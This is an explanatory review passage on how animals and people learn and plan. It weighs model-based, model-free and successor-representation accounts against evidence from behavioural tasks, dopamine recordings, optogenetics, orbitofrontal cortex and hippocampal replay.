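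1. People learn two sequences of three items, each ending in a different reward.
2. They then see the sequences again from the second item onwards. In one condition, the two rewards have changed places. In the other, the two third items have changed places, and each still brings its original reward.
3. Finally, they choose between the two first items, which they haven't seen since the first stage.

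Changing either the rewards or the sequences makes the previously worse starting item the better one. A model-based learner should therefore reverse its preference in both conditions, while a learner with only cached values should not reverse it in either. A learner with a successor representation should reverse its preference when the rewards change but not when the sequences do.

In two studies, people adjusted more flexibly to changed rewards than to changed sequences. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that people use a successor representation for partly flexible choices, and describe this as a more cognitive kind of habit.

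The comparison is better than the two-step task at separating a model from stored expectations, because it includes a change in sequence that a successor representation can't immediately take into account. It isn't decisive, though, because people who look ahead with a model might be slower to revise their beliefs about sequences than about rewards. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* adds that nobody yet knows how people acquire such a representation, although researchers have often assumed that they use temporal-difference learning.

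### Misunderstanding the task

Model-based learners can also look partly model-free. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) found that people given more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence.

An earlier poster by Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, explains how they changed the instructions to include a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions. Twenty-one people played a version about magic carpets, and 24 played one about spaceships. The researchers suspected that people in previous studies had planned with a mistaken model of the task.

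One of Akam and colleagues' simulations shows how such a mistake could look model-free. Their model-based learner could revise its estimates of the transitions. When it revised them very quickly, its choices depended more on whether it had won than on the interaction. If A had just led to *b*, the learner expected A to lead there again, so after winning in *b* it chose A again.

The median weight of 61% on model-free values in the original study is therefore weak evidence that people have a separate model-free system. Some participants may have believed that a rare transition gave them new information about the symbol they chose. But Feher da Silva and Hare's instructions could have changed how people decide as well as how well they understood the task, so their result doesn't prove that earlier participants were planning.

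Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020) likewise argue that whether people act in a model-based way depends mainly on their explicit knowledge of the task's structure. If they are right, a low score on the two-step task may reflect a lack of information rather than a preference for habits.

### Does the measure predict habits?

Gillan and colleagues tested whether people who look more model-based in the two-step task are also less prone to habits. They recruited 90 people online, all of whom had to pass a comprehension test. The participants played two separate two-step games, one for gold coins and one for silver, and paid one cent for each choice.

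After 200 trials, the researchers told participants that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more of those coins would be worth nothing. For the last 20 trials, the researchers hid the results of choices, as in an extinction test. A participant responding to the coins' current value should have stopped playing the worthless game and saved the cent.

People with a stronger model-based pattern during training were more likely to do this. The strength of the simple effect of winning, which is supposed to measure model-free learning, did not predict whether they kept playing.

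So the two-step measure captures something related to devaluation, despite its problems. The link might come from general attention or understanding, though Gillan and colleagues controlled for how often each person had failed the comprehension test. The model-free measure showed no such link, which fits poorly with the idea that cached values produce habits. It fits better with Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's proposal that habits contain no values, although a single correlational study can't settle the question.

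A person's score also depends on the environment. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage task to test whether people can learn to adjust their strategy, and report that people shift the balance between model-based and model-free control to suit the demands of the environment. Someone who uses a model only when it increases reward may look model-free in a task where planning does not increase reward, such as the original two-stage task.

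### Tests that still separate these learners

Akam and colleagues suggest occasionally reversing the transitions in the two-step task, so that A starts leading mainly to *b*. A win in *a* then no longer means that A is the better choice, so the fixed rules of the reward-as-cue and latent-state learners stop working. A model-based learner can adapt by revising its estimate of where A leads. A latent-state learner could cope only by tracking more complicated hidden states that combine the payoffs with the transitions.

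This change wouldn't reveal that a learner uses a successor representation, because the learner experiences the new transition directly after its first choice and can update that row of M. To reveal it, the experimenter has to change a later part of the route while the learner is away from the start, as in the locked-door example.

Sensory preconditioning is a similar test. When a light comes before a tone, the light's row records visits to the tone. If the tone is later followed by food, the light's row still contains no visits to food. The learner can pass only if it treats the tone itself as rewarding.

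The exploration experiment that Menezes and colleagues simulated in 2026 suggests another comparison, between two rats that have thoroughly explored the same maze in different ways. They should have much the same map but different successor representations, which store expected visits to each place. If one rat then learns faster, expected visits explain the difference better than a complete map does.

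A Dyna learner could pass all these tests without looking ahead when it chooses, so a test for looking ahead has to interfere with the choice itself. Akam and colleagues cite experiments in which a demanding second task disrupted people's model-based choices in the two-step task, but no longer did so after much more practice. The early disruption suggests that people were working something out as they chose. With practice, they may have switched to a rule like the latent-state learner's.

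## Brain recordings and interventions during learning

Learners that behave alike can compute different things, so neuroscientists have looked for the computations in the brain. They record neurons while an animal learns, or switch neurons on and off to see what changes. The best-known result from this work led researchers to use model-free learning as a theory of how the brain learns.

### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

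*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) discusses recordings from single neurons in the midbrain of monkeys. These neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger, in many other brain regions. In one task, a monkey got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due.

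The temporal-difference error behaves in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1, later rewards count in full, and nothing predicts the light:

| Moment | Error before training | Error after training | After training, no juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Juice is due | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Between 55% and 80% of dopamine neurons showed each kind of response. They fired similarly for a piece of apple and for juice, but did not respond this way to a puff of air on the hand. The signal therefore seemed to convey how much better things were than expected, which is all a learner with cached values needs, but not which reward had arrived.

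The drop in firing shows that the brain has information about when the juice is due. Schultz and colleagues reproduced the drop by giving their model a separate weight for each moment after the light, which amounts to a row of cached values. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents a stimulus over that time.

Recordings can't show that bursts of activity in dopamine neurons cause learning, but optogenetics can test this. A virus gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, and light from an implanted fibre then activates or silences them. Briefly activating dopamine neurons can mimic the effect of a positive prediction error on learning, and briefly silencing them can mimic that of a negative one. But an animal that approaches a cue after such training might have learned a cached value or an expectation of a particular food, so these experiments didn't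 establish what dopamine signals cause animals to learn.

### Responses to value the animal has never experienced

Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, recorded from 14 rats during sensory preconditioning. The rats first heard pairs of sounds without reward. For one rat, a clicker might have come before a tone, and a white noise before a siren. The tone then came with flavoured milk and the siren with nothing.

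The clicker had never preceded anything valuable, so a temporal-difference learner should respond to it no more than to the white noise. But in the final test, the 52 neurons that the researchers classed as dopamine neurons fired more to the clicker than to the noise. The difference averaged about 0.7 of its standard deviation across neurons, compared with about 0.6 for the tone and siren. The neurons that distinguished the tone from the siren most strongly also tended to distinguish the clicker from the noise (correlation 0.63).

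The researchers identified most of these neurons by their response pattern, a method that other work had validated in mice. Only four had the electrical waveform traditionally used to recognise dopamine neurons, but those four showed the same relationship.

The tone might have reminded the rats of the clicker while they were drinking the milk, and so given the clicker a cached value. Sadacca and colleagues tried to prevent this by always playing the clicker first and by giving the rats about three times as many trials with the tone and milk as with the clicker and tone. Sharpe and colleagues later found that rats won't press a lever for such a clicker, which is further evidence against a cached value. However, this finding also raises the possibility that the neurons were signalling an error about sensory events or about information, rather than value of any kind.

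On either interpretation, the response depends on the link between two neutral sounds, so it is good evidence that the rats had a model of transitions. The response doesn't show whether the clicker activated a representation of milk in particular, and the rats had no alternatives to compare.

Sadacca and colleagues cite a conflicting study, in which a sudden lack of salt did not immediately change how much dopamine a cue released in the nucleus accumbens. This is surprising because the rats in Robinson and Berridge's experiment approached the salt lever the first time they saw it while lacking salt. One possible explanation is that the dopamine neurons that supply the nucleus accumbens carry different information from those that supply other areas.

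### Dopamine and learning between neutral cues

A dopamine signal could draw on a model and still only train cached values. To find out what the signal teaches, researchers have to change it. Geoffrey Schoenbaum's laboratory did this in 2017 with a version of blocking that involved no reward in its first two stages:

1. A light preceded a sound, X, until the rats had learned that one led to the other.
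2. The light then appeared together with a new sound, C or D, and X followed as before. The light already predicted X, so the rats normally learned little about C or D.
3. On the trials with C, the researchers activated dopamine neurons for two seconds as X began. On the trials with D, they waited two to three minutes before activating them.
4. X then preceded sugar pellets for four days.
5. Finally, the rats heard C and D without any pellets.

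The 18 rats with light-sensitive dopamine neurons looked for food more often during C than during D. The 19 control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the light, treated the two sounds alike. The groups differed in their response to C by roughly three quarters of a standard deviation.

The researchers then devalued the pellets for five of the stimulated rats by making them ill straight after eating. They made another five ill about six hours before they ate pellets. The first group responded less to C than the second, by roughly 1.6 standard deviations, although this figure is very imprecise because the groups were so small. The rats seem to have learned that C led to X and used this to expect pellets, because a cached value for C would not have changed when the pellets were devalued.

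Artificial dopamine bursts may be stronger or longer than natural ones, so the laboratory also tested whether rats normally need dopamine to learn links between cues. In 17 other rats, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the change from one neutral cue to the next. These rats did not learn the link as well as 24 controls did.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues, 2020) repeated the blocking experiment with 16 rats and added a lever test to find out whether the bursts give value to a cue as well as linking it to the next event. The stimulated rats again looked for food during C, but they pressed a lever to get C no more than to get D. They did press for X, which had come before pellets. They also pressed a lever to have the same dopamine neurons activated. A burst could therefore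 reward an action without giving measurable value to the cue that came before the burst.

In a second experiment, with 28 rats, the two theories made opposite predictions. Twelve pairings of two neutral cues normally produce sensory preconditioning, but 48 weaken it, perhaps because the rats come to treat the second cue differently when it follows the first. If dopamine strengthens the link between the cues, bursts during 12 pairings should have the same effect as many more pairings and make the rats respond less, whereas if dopamine adds value, the rats should respond more. The bursts abolished the normal response, as the first theory predicts. This result is less convincing by itself than the blocking result, because bursts that disrupted learning would also have abolished the response.

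These experiments are well designed, but their statistical support is modest. In the three that activated dopamine neurons, the tests of whether stimulated rats differed from controls in how they responded to the two cues gave p-values of 0.049, 0.041 and 0.038, all just under the usual 0.05 threshold. All three experiments also come from the same laboratory. Together they provide reasonable evidence that dopamine can help animals learn which events follow which. They don't rule out a role for dopamine in learning cached values, since the same signal could support both kinds of learning.

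### Surprise about which reward arrives

An animal that expects pellets should be surprised by a different food that it likes equally, but a learner with only cached values should not be. According to *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, rat dopamine neurons and the human midbrain both respond to this kind of change.

This is direct evidence that the animal represents the outcome, provided the two rewards are worth the same to it. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, report that the pattern of activity across several dopamine neurons reflects what was wrong with the prediction. The 1997 description, in which the neurons respond alike to different rewards, may therefore have missed information that no single neuron carries.

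The older and newer findings may be compatible if dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting many features of events, including reward. These errors could then train a successor representation or a model of transitions with much the same rule that trains cached values. Dopamine would still signal a temporal-difference error, but not only about value.

Dopamine may also affect how people use a model once they have one. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes a study in which people made more model-based choices in the two-step task after taking L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels. In another study, Parkinson's patients made fewer such choices when they were off their dopamine medication. A drug changes dopamine levels for hours, so these results are of little help in understanding what brief bursts of dopamine do. The two-step task is also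 an imperfect test of planning.

*Dopamine role in learning and action inference* (Bogacz, 2020) proposes a more specific role for dopamine in planning. In this theory, some dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward available and the reward the animal's current plan would bring. This error is large when a hungry rat sees a lever but has not yet decided to press it, and it excites the neurons that prepare actions. The error disappears once the rat has a suitable plan, even before it moves. Other dopamine neurons signal the difference between the chosen action and the habitual one, which trains habits without values. The theory explains why a loss of dopamine makes it hard to start moving, but Bogacz supports it with simulations and existing data, not a new experiment.

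### What the orbitofrontal cortex contributes

Schoenbaum's laboratory had earlier inactivated rats' orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, during the final test of sensory preconditioning. The rats no longer responded to the preconditioned cue, but they still responded to the cue that had come with food. They therefore seemed to need the orbitofrontal cortex to infer that food was coming.

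Hart, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Responding to preconditioned cues is devaluation sensitive and requires orbitofrontal cortex*, tested whether rats also need the orbitofrontal cortex to learn the link between two neutral cues, before either has value. They silenced the region in 21 rats during every presentation of the neutral pairs, but not afterwards. These rats learned about the food cue as fast as 22 controls. But in the final test, the controls responded more to the preconditioned cue than to its comparison cue, while the other rats did not. The difference between the groups was again only just significant (p = 0.04).

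The researchers then took 13 of the control rats and paired the pellets with illness for some of them, to make the pellets unpleasant. On the first two test trials, those rats responded much less to the preconditioned cue than the others did. This fits the idea that the cue made rats expect pellets better than the idea that it had a cached value. The silencing result shows that the orbitofrontal cortex helps to build the model of the transitions that lead to that expected outcome.

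The experiment doesn't show that the region stores the link. Damage to the hippocampus and several other cortical areas also seems to impair the learning of links between neutral cues. Silencing the region might also have made rats pay less attention to the cues, though Hart and colleagues think this is less likely.

In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) tried to separate learning from choosing. They trained rats on a version of the two-step task in which the rat first pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. Each choice leads to its usual outcome port 80% of the time and to the other outcome port 20% of the time. The rat has no choice at the second step. One outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable times.

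In this design, the rat learns the values of the outcome ports from the water but chooses between the choice ports, so a model-based learner has to calculate the values of the choice ports from those of the outcome ports. A model that combined planning, a tendency to repeat earlier choices and two smaller biases described the rats' behaviour well, and adding model-free reinforcement learning did not improve the fit. This agrees with an earlier proposal by Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig that habits come from repetition and contain no values.

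The researchers recorded 477 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the orbitofrontal cortex of six rats. Of these, 36% tracked the value of the outcome port the rat was visiting, 13% tracked the value of the choice port it had picked, and only 7% tracked the difference in value between the two choice ports.

They then silenced the region in nine other rats. Silencing it while a rat was at the outcome port made the rat's next choice less consistent with planning, but silencing it just before and during the next choice had no detectable effect. Silencing at the outcome port weakened the influence of the two previous trials on the next choice but left the influence of the current trial's result intact.

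Another way of writing the usual prediction-error rule explains this odd pattern:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × reward

The old value summarises earlier results. If silencing removes it from the sum, the rat can still learn from the water it has just received but loses part of what it learned before. Miller and colleagues reproduced this pattern in a simulation by weakening the old value, but not by weakening the effect of reward or the values of the choice ports. They conclude that the orbitofrontal cortex supplies an expectation to a learning process elsewhere in the brain.

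The task closely resembles the simplified version that Akam and colleagues simulated, in which a learner that only tracks which second stage is currently good makes choices much like a planner's. The good fit is therefore weaker evidence that the rats were planning than it seems. The distinction between learning and choosing probably still holds, because such a learner would also have to update its estimate after each outcome.

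The two-step result seems to conflict with the finding that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex at the final test of sensory preconditioning. One likely reason is that the preconditioned rats had to combine two facts for the first time, while Miller's rats had made the same kind of choice thousands of times. Rats may need the region to make a new inference but not to repeat a familiar one.

### Sequences in the hippocampus

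Most evidence about whether animals look ahead comes from the hippocampus. It contains place cells, each of which fires mainly when the animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses, these cells sometimes fire in sequence, tracing a path in a fraction of a second that the rat would take several seconds to walk. Researchers call this replay and can decode the path by recording many cells at once.

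In 2013, Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from hippocampal place cells in rats exploring an open arena with 36 food wells. The food alternated between a "home" well, which stayed the same for the session, and a well the rat could not predict. Before a rat set off for home, its place cells tended to fire in a sequence that traced a path from its current position to the home well. This path resembled the one the rat then took, even when it had not made that journey before.

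A learner with only cached values cannot represent a path to a goal, let alone one it has never taken. The result is better evidence for a cognitive map than the sunburst maze experiment, and suggests the hippocampus can join known places into a new route. But the rat already knew where it was going, so the sequences don't show that it compared one destination with another.

In 2007, Adam Johnson and David Redish found that when rats paused at a junction, the position decoded from their neural activity moved ahead of them, first down one arm and then down the other. In 2009, Matthijs van der Meer and Redish reported that some reward-responsive neurons in the ventral striatum also fired where rats had to choose. Together, the findings suggest that rats imagine each arm and assess what they would find there, but neither study shows that this assessment determined which way the rats went.

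In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues tested whether replay reflects past experience or prepares for the next choice. Their rats looked for food in a maze with eight arms. One arm provided food for a while, then the food moved and the rats had to search for it again. Replay before a choice favoured places where the rat had earlier found food and places it had not visited recently, as one would expect if replay helps to preserve memories. If replay were a plan, it should have favoured the arm the rat was about to enter, but its content had little to do with the next choice.

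This result suggests another explanation for Pfeiffer and Foster's. The home well in their experiment was both the rat's next destination and the place where it had most often found food, so a bias towards past rewards could explain why many sequences ended there. That bias doesn't explain as well why the sequences resembled the path the rat then took. The tasks also differed, since a rat in an open arena has to work out a route from its current position, while a rat in Gillespie's maze only has to pick an arm.

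Replay could also improve later choices without representing the next one, as Dyna's simulated steps do. It would then be background planning and wouldn't necessarily match the animal's next move.

In 2012, Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity in which replay occurs while rats learned a W-shaped track. The rats made more errors when they had to remember which arm they had last visited, but not when they only had to return to the centre. Their learning therefore depended on these bursts. But the researchers interrupted every burst, whatever path it contained, so the experiment can't show whether the rats were using replays of past paths, future paths or both.

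In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues activated the place cells that represented the location of a reward while mice ran through a virtual corridor, and the mice licked as if they had reached that location. This meets the definition of an internal representation, because activity that stood for a place guided behaviour suited to that place. The experiment involved only a single place, though, not a route or a choice between two.

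### Does dopamine signal errors or causes?

A different theory of how animals learn about cues and rewards also challenges the temporal-difference account of dopamine. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that animals learn mainly by looking back, when a reward arrives, at what came before it. In their theory, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to look for its cause.

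Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, explain the difference with a cue that precedes every reward but leads to one only 10% of the time. Looking forward, the association is weak, at 10%. Looking back, it is perfect. The animal can calculate the forward prediction from the backward one by Bayes' rule:

P(reward after cue) = P(cue before reward) × rate of rewards / rate of cues

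With 100 cues and 10 rewards, this gives 1 × 10/100, or 10%.

The 2022 paper reported several results that the researchers thought prediction errors could not explain. For example, when mice repeatedly received drops of sucrose at random times, their dopamine response to the drops grew. A prediction error should stay the same or shrink as the mice come to expect sucrose in that setting.

Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the temporal-difference account in 2025. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then added extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without a cue, the mice licked less in response to the original cue, and their dopamine response to it fell. When a second cue preceded each extra reward, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. The researchers argued that the retrospective theory could not explain this difference.

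A temporal-difference learner can explain it if it also learns the value of waiting. If the cue is worth 1 and waiting is worth 0, the prediction error when the cue appears is 1. If unannounced rewards raise the value of waiting to 0.4, the error falls to 0.6. Rewards announced by a second cue add their value to that cue rather than to waiting. The explanation depends on how the learner represents the time between trials, which Schultz and colleagues had left open. To show that their chosen representation wasn't just convenient, Qian and colleagues trained recurrent networks by temporal-difference learning, and the networks developed a similar one.

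*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the time between them. Mice would then learn as much from six rewards in an hour as from sixty. The Rescorla-Wagner rule with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would instead reach 47% of its final value after six rewards and 99.8% after sixty. The finding is strong evidence against a fixed learning rate per trial, but weaker evidence against learning from prediction errors, because a learner could adjust its learning rate to the time between rewards.

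Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024) also make timing central in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, arguing that behaviour depends on how much information a cue gives about when a reward will come.

If a cue keeps appearing without reward, an animal stops responding to it but relearns quickly once the rewards return. According to the retrospective theory, the forward prediction falls to zero, but without rewards the animal has no occasion to revise its memory of what comes before them. In 2026, Jeong and colleagues tested the theory's prediction that erasing this memory requires rewards that arrive without the cue.

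Mice first learned that each of two tones led to sucrose half the time. One group then heard tone A without sucrose until they stopped licking in response. A second group also heard A without sucrose, but tone B still led to sucrose on other trials. Both groups later heard B without sucrose too, and then the researchers again followed each tone with sucrose half the time. The first group licked in response to A again within a few trials. The second group relearned as slowly as it had first learned, and 40% of its mice never relearned.

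The researchers then repeated the second procedure, but silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds starting at each sucrose delivery. These mice relearned A quickly, so the forgetting seems to have required dopamine at the time of the reward, even though the reward followed a different tone.

The second group might have relearned slowly because they had learned that A, unlike B, signals no sucrose, and not because they had lost the memory. A further experiment makes this less likely. Mice heard A alone without sucrose for five days, and only then heard B with sucrose. They never heard A during the period when rewards were available, yet they too were slow to relearn it.

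That experiment also counts against theories in which the animal protects its old memory by inferring that it is in a new context, because the mice should have inferred this before the rewards for B began. Jeong and colleagues also report that a recurrent network trained on prediction errors couldn't reproduce the difference between the first two groups. But the paper is a preprint from the laboratory that proposed the theory, and a different network or representation might do better.

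If the retrospective theory is right, even simple conditioning involves recording which events precede others, and such a record is more like a model than a cached value. Under the temporal-difference account, the signals in these experiments can still be errors in predicting the amount of reward. Confirming either account would not show that the mice evaluated alternatives, because the sucrose came whether or not they licked.
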